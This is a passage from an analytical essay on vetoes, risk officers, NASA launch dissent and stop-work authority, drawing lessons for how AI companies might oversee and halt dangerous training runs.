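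With specialists as accurate as the one in the example, a single reviewer misses 30% of dangerous runs and stops 20% of safe ones. If two reviewers must both approve, they miss 9% and stop 36%. If either reviewer's approval is enough, they miss 51% and stop 4%. At a loss of 10,000, requiring three approvals is worth more than requiring two, but requiring a fourth stops so many more safe runs that the value falls slightly.

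A committee can reduce both kinds of error. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should need. If three such specialists review each run and two objections stop it, they miss 22% of the dangerous runs and stop 10% of the safe ones. At a loss of 1,000, using three specialists instead of one raises the value from 6.48 to 7.85. The improvement again depends on their mistakes being unrelated, so three people who read the same summary may be little better than one.

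These calculations also assume that the number of approvals required doesn't change how people judge a run, but Garfagnini and colleagues think it does. An expert who knows that somebody else can still refuse may say yes on weaker evidence. In their model, a neutral decision-maker with some knowledge of her own does better to hear the expert's advice and decide alone than to require both of them to vote yes.

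This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. If each can block a run, each may rely on the other to do it. The comparison is imperfect because the model has one neutral person and one biased person, while both of Anthropic's decision-makers have a stake in the company.

### When an independent risk manager makes no difference

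A risk manager with a veto can improve decisions without using it often, because people who expect a refusal may not make the proposal. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, modelled this for a trading floor. A trader chooses between two investments, and a risk manager approves or blocks her choice. Both see a signal of which investment is more likely to succeed. The trader's pay makes her prefer the riskier one even when the signal favours the other. A risk manager who is paid differently may disagree, and the trader has to take that into account when she chooses.

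Suppose the signal in the model is right 80% of the time. If nobody checks her, the trader follows it as long as a success with the riskier investment pays her less than four times as much as a success with the safer one. Adding a risk manager raises that limit to 16 times if his reward is the same for either investment and his chance of approving rises in proportion to his expected reward.

A risk manager's protection can fail in several ways. If the trader's bonus is large enough, the risk of a refusal no longer deters her. If the risk manager also earns four times as much from the riskier investment, the limit falls from 16 back to four, the same as without him. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, he raises the limit only from 1.5 to 2.25. Similarly, an independent safety officer at an AI company would add little while tests for dangerous behaviour remain poor.

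The trader can also win over the risk manager, for example by helping him get a better-paid job on the trading floor. Landier and colleagues mention Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised bets cost the French bank Société Générale about €5 billion. He had moved to trading from the back office, which processes and checks trades, and the bank's inquiry described collusion by an employee assigned to handle his trades. People also move between capability and safety work at AI companies. A safety officer who hopes to join a research team next year has a reason to avoid making enemies there, even if nobody offers anything improper.

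### What happened when banks gave risk officers power

Banks have tried this on a large scale. Traders and lenders know their own deals best and earn more when business grows. From the 1990s, many banks appointed a chief risk officer to monitor risks to the whole bank. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested these officers.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected data on 72 American companies that owned banks and held 78% of the banking system's assets. In 1994, 40% of those in the sample had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. Having one is weak evidence of the officer's power, so Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from six facts. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.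 The other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

They measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of its trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. Across 1995 to 2010, a stronger risk function one year went with lower tail risk the next. But the index was not linked to share returns in ordinary years, so shareholders would have seen little reward for a strong risk officer before the crisis.

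The unadjusted figures show the same pattern, but less clearly. Banks in the upper half of the index had significantly lower tail risk on average than those in the lower half, but the simple correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was not statistically significant. Adjusting for size and other differences matters because banks with riskier businesses often had stronger risk functions. Those with larger derivatives trading operations, for example, tended to score higher on the index.

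The harder problem is the direction of cause and effect. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also choose a powerful risk officer, in which case its caution explains both. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for this by examining banks after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. Banks with high tail risk that year scored 0.075 lower on the index in later years than other banks did. The average score in 2009 was 0.73. The banks most in need of a stronger risk officer had not caught up, which suggests that a lasting culture shaped both their risks and their controls.

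To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays the same. A bank could still have become more cautious in a given year, and so both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli accept that their effect is very hard to separate from the risk officer's. Their study is good evidence that banks with powerful risk officers had smaller disasters, but weaker evidence that the officers were the reason.

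### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) comes closer to the question of independence. They studied 372 North American banks, 49 of which had a chief risk officer on the executive board. For about 85 mostly larger banks, they also recorded whether the officer reported to the board of directors or to the chief executive. They compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits over 2007 and 2008.

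Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others in the sample, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the study's other measures of risk governance made no significant difference. Aebi and colleagues had expected the reporting line to matter because a chief executive's pursuit of growth may conflict with a risk officer's efforts to limit risk.

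The crisis cannot have caused these reporting lines, since the data on them come from 2006. But directors who insist on hearing from the risk officer may also be more careful in other ways, and Aebi and colleagues could not rule that out. They also examined 19 measures of governance, so one could appear to matter by chance. Their prediction about the reporting line makes chance a less likely explanation, though 85 banks in one crisis is a small sample.

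Other studies that Aebi and colleagues review give little support to the idea that knowledge or independence is enough by itself. Minton and colleagues found that American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk, and did better before the crisis but worse during it. Erkens and colleagues studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis, while Cornett and colleagues found the opposite for about 300 American banks.

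One explanation for the poor returns of banks with independent boards is that these boards raised more capital during the crisis, which protected creditors at the expense of shareholders. An AI company's board that put outsiders ahead of shareholders in the same way might be doing what the public would want, so share returns are a doubtful measure of how well a veto protects outsiders. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, adds that a large loss does not prove that risk managers failed, because the bank may have taken a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

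Having a lot to lose did not make chief executives safer judges either. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' pay was tied more closely to the share price, and some signs that they did worse. The chief executives lost heavily because they had not sold their shares in advance, so they probably had not seen the danger. However, Bebchuk and colleagues found that top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out large sums before those banks collapsed. The first finding suggests that executives misjudged the risk, and the second that they had less at stake than it seemed. Raising w, the share of the loss that a person bears, corrects only the second problem.

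### Did risk officers encourage risk?

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, were much less favourable about risk officers. They followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those appointing a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that later caused trouble. They offer two explanations. Many of the officers saw their job as raising the bank's value by taking risks more cleverly, and recommended derivatives for that purpose. Managers of trading desks may also have policed their own risk-taking less once someone else was responsible for policing it.

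The study has its own reverse-causation problem, because a bank that planned to expand in derivatives had a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli reported in a 2010 draft that banks with strong risk functions in 2006 traded fewer derivatives, but in the later version they reported that banks with larger derivatives operations had stronger risk functions.

The two studies also differed in what they measured. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened after a bank created the post, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index rose with the officer's rank and pay. In the years Ellul and Yerramilli studied, banks had a chief risk officer about 81% of the time, but the officer was among the five best-paid people only about 21% of the time. Appointing an officer may therefore have encouraged traders to take more risks, while the few powerful officers held them back.

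## What did NASA change after its engineers were overruled?

NASA lost space shuttles in 1986 and 2003 after its managers discounted engineers' concerns. Before the first loss, the engineers could only advise. After the second, investigators urged NASA to give control of technical rules to people outside the shuttle programme. In 2006 the head of NASA went ahead with a launch that its chief engineer and chief safety officer had both voted against.

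### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger was due to launch from Florida on the morning of January 28, 1986. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed that work. Each booster came in sections, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. NASA listed the seal as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

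On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later reported that after a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, told his superior, Stanley Reinartz, that NASA should not launch if Thiokol continued to object.

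A larger teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber is harder and seals more slowly. He compared using it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Hot gas had got past the first ring in a joint on each booster, leaving jet-black grease around almost a third of one joint's circumference.

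The evidence had an obvious weakness, because gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, although it left less soot. NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, still recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

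Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected the reasoning. He argued that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first failed. He also objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said NASA might have to wait until April to launch under such a limit. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, said he could not recommend a launch either.

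Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend a launch.

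At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out their reasons, which were that the first ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the second would seal if the first did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his comments in an advisory capacity. The next morning, a joint in the right-hand booster failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

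### How the burden of proof moved

Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to launch. Lund testified that the roles had switched that evening without his noticing: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His engineers had good reason to doubt the seals but could not prove that they would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of the joints held.

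No new evidence during those thirty minutes made a cold launch look safer. But Thiokol no longer had to show that the boosters were safe. Its engineers had to show that they were dangerous, so uncertainty about the cold became a reason to launch rather than wait.

NASA treated another contractor's doubts the same way the next morning, when ice covered parts of the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, noted that Rockwell did not insist on a delay. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and concluded that the ice had not caused the accident. But if NASA had required a clear "go" from every contractor, an ambiguous answer would have been enough to stop the countdown.

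The Commission asked Aldrich and three other senior officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and none had. Late on January 27, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his level. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who made the final decision would have launched if they had known all the facts.

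### Pressure, or damage that had come to seem normal

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had together come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that managers had not knowingly risked the astronauts' lives.

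The original design did not allow for any such damage. When damage first appeared, engineers studied it and decided the joint could tolerate it. They then took further damage as a sign that the joint was behaving as expected, and each safe return made slightly worse damage seem acceptable. In July 1985 NASA imposed a launch restriction because of the seals, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

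Boisjoly had not fully accepted the damage, and had warned in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". But even he testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly in conditions like those of earlier flights.

The Commission's explanation better fits the half-hour in which Thiokol's managers changed their minds, because their engineers had given them no new reason to launch. Vaughan's better fits the preceding years, when both engineers and managers approved flight after flight. A veto can help an engineer resist an impatient customer, but Vaughan's explanation implies a limit, because an engineer who shares the customer's mistaken confidence will not use the veto.

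### Would a veto have saved Challenger?

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework left decisions to the company's leadership. In 2023 a critic of the framework proposed that four groups should each have to approve a risky step. The critic argued that this rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could advise against it but not veto it.

Thiokol already had something close to a veto. Hardy had said he would not go against the company, and Lovingood had advised Reinartz not to either. But the company's position was whatever Kilminster told NASA. Once he and the other managers changed it, the engineers' continued opposition had no formal effect.

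Giving a veto to Thiokol's head of engineering might not have helped either. Lund, who held that post, had presented the recommendation against launching but abandoned it when Mason asked him to think like a manager. NASA's safety staff would probably not have used a veto. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

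The launch would have been stopped if Boisjoly or Thompson had personally held a veto that their managers couldn't withdraw. The critic's argument therefore works only for a veto held by the working engineers. They would also have needed protection from their employer, since Mason could otherwise have pressured them as he pressured Lund.

### Columbia and the safety staff who stayed silent

After Challenger, the Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programmes it checked. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA carried out little of this recommendation. It created a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but the office's head did not have direct authority over safety work across the agency. That work still depended on other programmes and NASA centres for money. Government auditors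 criticised the arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and NASA had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers therefore had to prove that the strike was dangerous without images that could have shown the damage. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

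The board concluded that NASA had again made engineers prove that a situation was unsafe when it should have required proof that it was safe. Safety staff had attended the relevant meetings but said very little. They depended on the shuttle programme for funding, which made the programme harder for them to challenge, and the board thought they also lacked the resources to do their own analysis.

A task force had suggested in 2002 that NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety group should each hold a "key" to a launch, so that any of the three could stop a flight. The board agreed that an independent group should be able to halt preparations, but it did not consider the three-key plan a perfect solution. It wanted the independent experts involved much earlier than the final vote.

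The board's main recommendation was a technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide which faults counted as abnormal and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying "The programme should not be deciding its own margins".

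Control over waivers addresses the cause Vaughan identified more directly than a launch veto does. Mulloy could waive the restriction on the O-rings six times because he had the authority to do so. Under the board's proposal, someone with no schedule to meet would have had to approve each waiver, and would have had six chances to ask why the seals were still being damaged.

The board took much of this idea from the US Navy's submarine programmes, which separate the people who own technical requirements from those who manage cost and schedule. It also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets and confirms in writing that they are ready for launch. Its technical staff of about 2,200 could do their own tests and calculations. According to the board, rockets launched with its help failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The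 two groups may have used different rockets and budgets, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the checks. But the example shows that reviewers can be both independent and well informed if there is enough money to employ them in sufficient numbers.

### Who can object at NASA, and who accepts the risk

NASA first created an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests, analysis and reviews. Over the next few years it also set up technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. The officials who hold these roles report through their own chains of command to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief medical officer, who answer to NASA's head, the Administrator. A programme manager who wants to launch therefore cannot dismiss an official who objects.

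Under these rules, the relevant technical authorities must agree that the remaining risk is acceptable before a programme manager can formally accept it. If human lives are at stake, the people taking the risk must also consent. The manager who wants the work done remains accountable for accepting the risk.

Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. The two sides then take the dissent to the next level of both management and the technical authority, and it can rise level by level to the Administrator. NASA prefers to settle a dissent before acting, but a manager may go ahead in the meantime after informing the level above.

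### When the safety chief and the chief engineer said no

NASA's most prominent test of dissent came in June 2006, while it was still developing this system and was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. The concern was again foam, this time on 37 "ice/frost ramps", which covered metal fittings on the fuel tank. Engineers had found cracks beneath the thick foam. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds (about 40 grams), but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that a piece that size could do catastrophic damage if it came off at the worst time and place.

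NASA rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", and Discovery became the first shuttle cleared to fly with a system formally classed as unacceptable. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, favoured flying, but he had put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he thought the danger was too great for him to accept alone. The question therefore went to the Administrator, Michael Griffin.

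At the two-day readiness review, Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, declared themselves "no-go". They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the launch. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable. But the engineers were divided, and the office responsible for the fuel tank supported the launch.

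Griffin gave his reasons in a briefing on June 17, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He doubted that a disaster was "probable", since the ramps had caused none in 114 flights, and the models predicted more damage than NASA had seen. He also wanted to be sure a new design would be better, and an earlier attempt had failed in a wind tunnel. The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and waiting would squeeze the flights needed to finish the International Space Station into the last years. Griffin feared this would create more dangerous schedule pressure.

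His most important argument was that the foam threatened the shuttle but not its crew. Damage would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could inspect it. If they could not repair it, they could wait on the space station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA expected to have a rescue shuttle ready about six weeks after a call for help. O'Connor acknowledged that it was a problem for this plan that the rescue shuttle would have the same ramps.

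O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal. They wrote on the launch certificate that they were "no-go" but did not object to the flight, because they thought the crew could return safely. O'Connor told Harwood that the risk was unacceptable for the shuttle programme to take but that the Administrator had the authority to accept it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor had voted "no-go" partly to make sure Griffin decided. In a joint statement quoted in Harwood's *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (2006), the two men said the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

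Griffin treated their votes as advice. He said NASA would not need an Administrator if every senior official had to agree. His two advisers were independent of the shuttle programme but not of Griffin, who was also responsible for completing the space station by its deadline. OpenAI's rules put its chief executive in a similar position.

In 1986 the officials who approved the launch had not heard the objections. In 2006 the person who accepted the risk had listened to the objectors for two days, and he publicly explained why he disagreed. Like Boisjoly, the dissenters could not block the decision, but they did not have to depend on a chain of managers to relay their objections.

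### Why a safe landing did not settle the argument

Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17. That outcome is weak evidence about who was right, because even a flight too risky to approve would probably have landed safely.

According to Harwood, "probable" meant that a catastrophe was likely over about 100 flights with the same ramps. If "likely" means an even chance, the risk on each flight was about 0.7%. So even if O'Connor and Scolese had judged the danger correctly, Discovery would have had a better than 99% chance of avoiding a disaster caused by the ramps. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, the same risk would have given about an 11% chance of losing a shuttle.

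Griffin's record of 114 flights was weak evidence, for the same reason that the Moon's survival was weak evidence in the collider debate. At a risk of 0.7% per flight, the shuttles would have had about a 45% chance of completing all 114 without a disaster caused by the ramps. At 3% per flight, that chance would have been only about 3%, so the record did count against a risk that large.

Better statistics could not have settled the whole dispute either. Griffin was willing to risk a shuttle to finish the station on time, and said he would try to shut the programme down if NASA lost another. O'Connor and Scolese wanted the ramps fixed first, whatever the delay. Both believed the crew had a way home, so the case does not show what would have happened if they had told Griffin that the astronauts were likely to die and he had still wanted to launch.

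## Does it work to let anyone on the job stop it?

The two NASA officials who voted against the 2006 launch were among the agency's most senior people, but they could only advise. Oil companies, refineries and government laboratories give people of much lower rank a stronger power, called stop-work authority. It lets anyone on a job, including a welder, a deckhand or a visiting engineer, halt the work at once without first having to prove any expertise.

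Letting anyone stop the job, like adding vetoes, catches more dangers but also stops more safe work. If ten people work on a job and each would notice a given danger one time in five, at least one of them will notice it 89% of the time, provided they judge independently. If each would wrongly stop a safe job one time in 50, the group will stop 18% of safe jobs. An employer can tolerate that if a stop lasts a few minutes, but not if it lasts a week.

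### How a stop works under American law

The US government made stop-work authority compulsory offshore in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. The rule, section 250.1930 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*), applies to any "imminent risk or danger", meaning a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm.

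Suppose a welder on an oil platform smells gas and tells the others to stop. They must comply immediately, whatever their rank. The person in charge of the work makes sure it stops in an orderly way, since dropping a half-finished task could hurt someone. The rule leaves the next steps largely to the company. Typically, the welder notifies a supervisor, they look for the source of the gas, and a crew fixes the fault.

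Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" determines that there is no imminent danger. The company must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable. Under section 250.1931, the company chooses this person, who makes the final decisions about activities on the facility. Everyone aboard must know who this person is at all times. If a mobile rig is working alongside a platform, one person must hold authority over both.

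Anyone may therefore stop the work, but only the person management chooses may restart it. That person can end the welder's stop after five minutes by deciding there is no leak.

The US Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear weapons plants and research laboratories, has a narrower rule. Section 851.20, in the eCFR's *Worker Safety and Health Program*, requires contractors to have procedures for workers to stop or decline a task. The workers must reasonably believe that the task poses an imminent risk of death or another serious hazard to workers, and that there is too little time to use the normal channels. They may stop work without reprisal, but only "in a justifiable and responsible manner". The *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* at Jefferson Lab, one of the department's physics laboratories, is broader and lets everyone stop work when conditions appear to pose a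 hazard.

Neither federal rule would suit a training run without changes. The Department of Energy's rule protects workers but not outsiders. Both rules also apply only when danger is imminent, which may not be apparent in a dangerous run until it is too late. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) criticises the offshore rule for this. Hazardous industries rely on several barriers, so losing one rarely causes an immediate disaster, but the board thinks the loss of a critical barrier should be reason enough to stop. For a training run, that would mean stopping when the monitoring fails, even if no agent has misbehaved.

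### Who may restart the work

The Chemical Safety Board also objected to leaving every restart to management. Managers may be far from the site or unfamiliar with the task, and each hour of delay costs them money.

Other countries bring in a regulator. On British installations, if two or more of the workers' elected safety representatives see an imminent risk, the installation manager must report it to a government inspector. A regulator that prohibits the activity also decides when it can restart. In Norway, a safety representative can halt work that poses an immediate danger until the labour inspectorate decides whether it may continue. In Australia, a safety representative who disagrees with a supervisor can ask for an inspection, and work resumes only once the regulator finds it safe.

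The board wanted American workers to have a similar right when they disagree with management about a restart. It expected workers to use this right rarely, because the possibility of an inspection gives both sides a reason to settle the disagreement themselves.

### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority before any law required it. Transocean, which owned the rig, told its employees that each of them had an "obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident from occurring". Bromwich, then head of the offshore safety regulator, told Congress that nobody aboard stopped work on April 20, 2010, although the crew had several reasons to (*Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, 2011).

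BP had hired the rig to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and that day the crew was sealing the well so that the rig could leave. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. Heavy drilling mud also held them down, but the crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. First they had to check the cement with a negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in the well. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays down, but if it has failed, oil and gas flow in and the pressure rises.

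The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe, but it rose again. They thought fluid was leaking past a rubber seal, so they tightened it and tried again, but the pressure still rose. They then switched to the kill line, the pipe named in the drilling permit for the test. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, yet the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds per square inch. Both pipes led into the same well, so the readings should have agreed. Thick fluid the crew had pumped down earlier had probably blocked the kill line.

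The crew discussed the mismatch for about 80 minutes, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The toolpusher, who supervised the drilling crew, reportedly attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above the seal squeezed the fluid below it up the drill pipe. Investigators later found no support for this theory. But the toolpusher was experienced and highly respected, and the driller said he had seen the same thing before. One of BP's two supervisors on the rig accepted their explanation. The other questioned it, and his colleagues teased him.

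At 7:55 p.m. the crew accepted the test and went on replacing the mud. Oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:50 and reached the rig at about 9:40. The explosions killed 11 people, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf.

### Did the crew miss the danger, or not dare to act?

Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) reports that federal investigators counted the crew's failure to stop work among the contributing causes. That finding does not explain why the crew carried on. A promise of no reprisals can help workers who see a danger but are afraid to speak, but it does nothing for those who think the job is safe.

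The people who accepted the test mostly seem to have thought the job was safe. They were on the rig themselves, and the Chemical Safety Board reasoned that they would have stopped if they had thought a blowout was a real possibility. It found strong signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. The crew had regained control of this well several times, a different pressure test had gone well earlier that day, and others had called the cement job a success. One BP supervisor remembered about 50 earlier tests, none of which had failed.

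Having ten people watch for problems helps only if they judge separately, and the crew did not. They talked until most of them shared one explanation, which came from one of the most respected people present. Each person who accepted it made it more convincing to the rest without checking it independently.

They also had no agreed standard for what counted as a failed test. The National Commission that investigated the spill for the White House found that neither the industry nor its regulator had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. BP and Transocean had no procedures of their own and had not formally trained their staff to run it. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that apparently nobody in authority on shore had to examine the results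 before work continued.

Knowledge that might have helped the Deepwater Horizon's crew never reached them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that a knowledgeable BP engineer was visiting the rig but nobody asked him about the odd readings, Claims Journal (2011) reported. The commission thought the blowout might never have happened if someone had. Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* describes a similar near miss that Transocean had in the North Sea four months earlier, when gas entered a well after the crew had declared a pressure test a success. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The commission blamed "an overall failure of management" as well as a series of missteps.

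Reluctance to speak up also played some part. A contractor, the mudlogger, monitored the well's instruments from a windowless office near the rig floor. He was uneasy about how much fluid the crew was moving around, which made his readings harder to interpret, but he did not say so. His colleague on the day shift had complained, and the transfers had continued. The mudlogger later testified that he had phoned to ask about the pumps, and that the assistant driller had answered curtly and hung up. But speaking up might not have been enough, because he had missed the argument over the pressure test and assumed from the continuing work that the test had gone well.

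Circumstances discouraged anyone from causing a delay. The job was more than $58 million over budget, and the rig was six weeks behind BP's schedule for moving to another well. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships and rigs, had surveyed the crew that March at Transocean's request, and 46% said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

### How often do people speak up?

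Companies can count the times someone stopped a job, but not the times someone considered stopping it and decided not to, so researchers usually ask workers to remember. The RAD Group, an American safety consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 workers and reported in 2011 that they had intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Many of those who kept quiet expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The firm sells intervention training, so it has an interest in finding a problem, and workers may misremember how often they spoke up.

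The psychologists Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote found something similar in aviation, where training in speaking up is well established. In 2012 they reported that 1,751 surveyed crew members at a European airline had stayed silent in about half of the situations in which they thought they should speak up. Both surveys concern speaking up in general, which is easier than halting an oil rig, so people probably use formal stop-work authority in a smaller share of the cases that call for it.

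Workers may be afraid to stop a job even when they have the authority to do so. After a 2012 explosion on an oil platform owned by Black Elk, the offshore regulator found that contractors had not stopped the work because they feared for their jobs. After a 1999 fire at the Tosco refinery in California, workers told the Chemical Safety Board that they felt pressure not to use their stop-work authority because of its effect on production.

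The offshore rule may add another fear because it gives workers the "responsibility and authority" to stop dangerous work. After an accident, an employer could blame them for not stopping it. The board worried that workers would therefore try not to notice dangerous activities. British and Norwegian law give safety representatives the power to stop work without the duty to do so, and Norwegian representatives are not liable for what a stop costs the company. An AI company could likewise promise that a junior engineer who pauses a run will not be liable for the cost, even if the engineer turns out to be wrong.

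### Toyota's cord

Car workers at Toyota stop work far more readily. A worker who finds a defect or falls behind pulls a cord beside the assembly line, and a light and a chime summon the team leader. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, which usually takes less than a minute, one section of the line stops. Kazuhiro Mishina reported in a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

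Someone who has already pulled the cord ten times today needs no courage to pull it again. On a rig, a stop is rare and conspicuous, and the person who causes one may have to explain it to everybody aboard. BP was paying about $1 million a day for the Deepwater Horizon and its services, while the disaster cost tens of billions. If a blowout would cost $20 billion, a day's delay was worth the money if it cut the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 20,000. But the crew would have seen the cost of the delay and might never have known what it had prevented.

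Toyota's system also gives workers a milder option than a full stop, because pulling the cord first brings help. On the Deepwater Horizon, that could have meant calling in the visiting engineer. Toyota shows that people will stop work often when doing so is normal and causes little disruption. It doesn't show that they will recognise a danger they have never seen, since a missing bolt is much easier to recognise than a failing well.

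### The officer who can destroy a rocket

Rocket launches use the opposite arrangement, in which one trained person can order a very expensive stop. Before an American launch, specialists work out where falling debris could hurt people and draw limits on a map. During the flight, a range safety officer watches where the rocket would come down if its engines cut out at that moment. If that point crosses a limit, the officer sends a radio command that destroys the rocket. The officer's job is to protect the public, while other people are responsible for the mission. When Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters kept flying out of control, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

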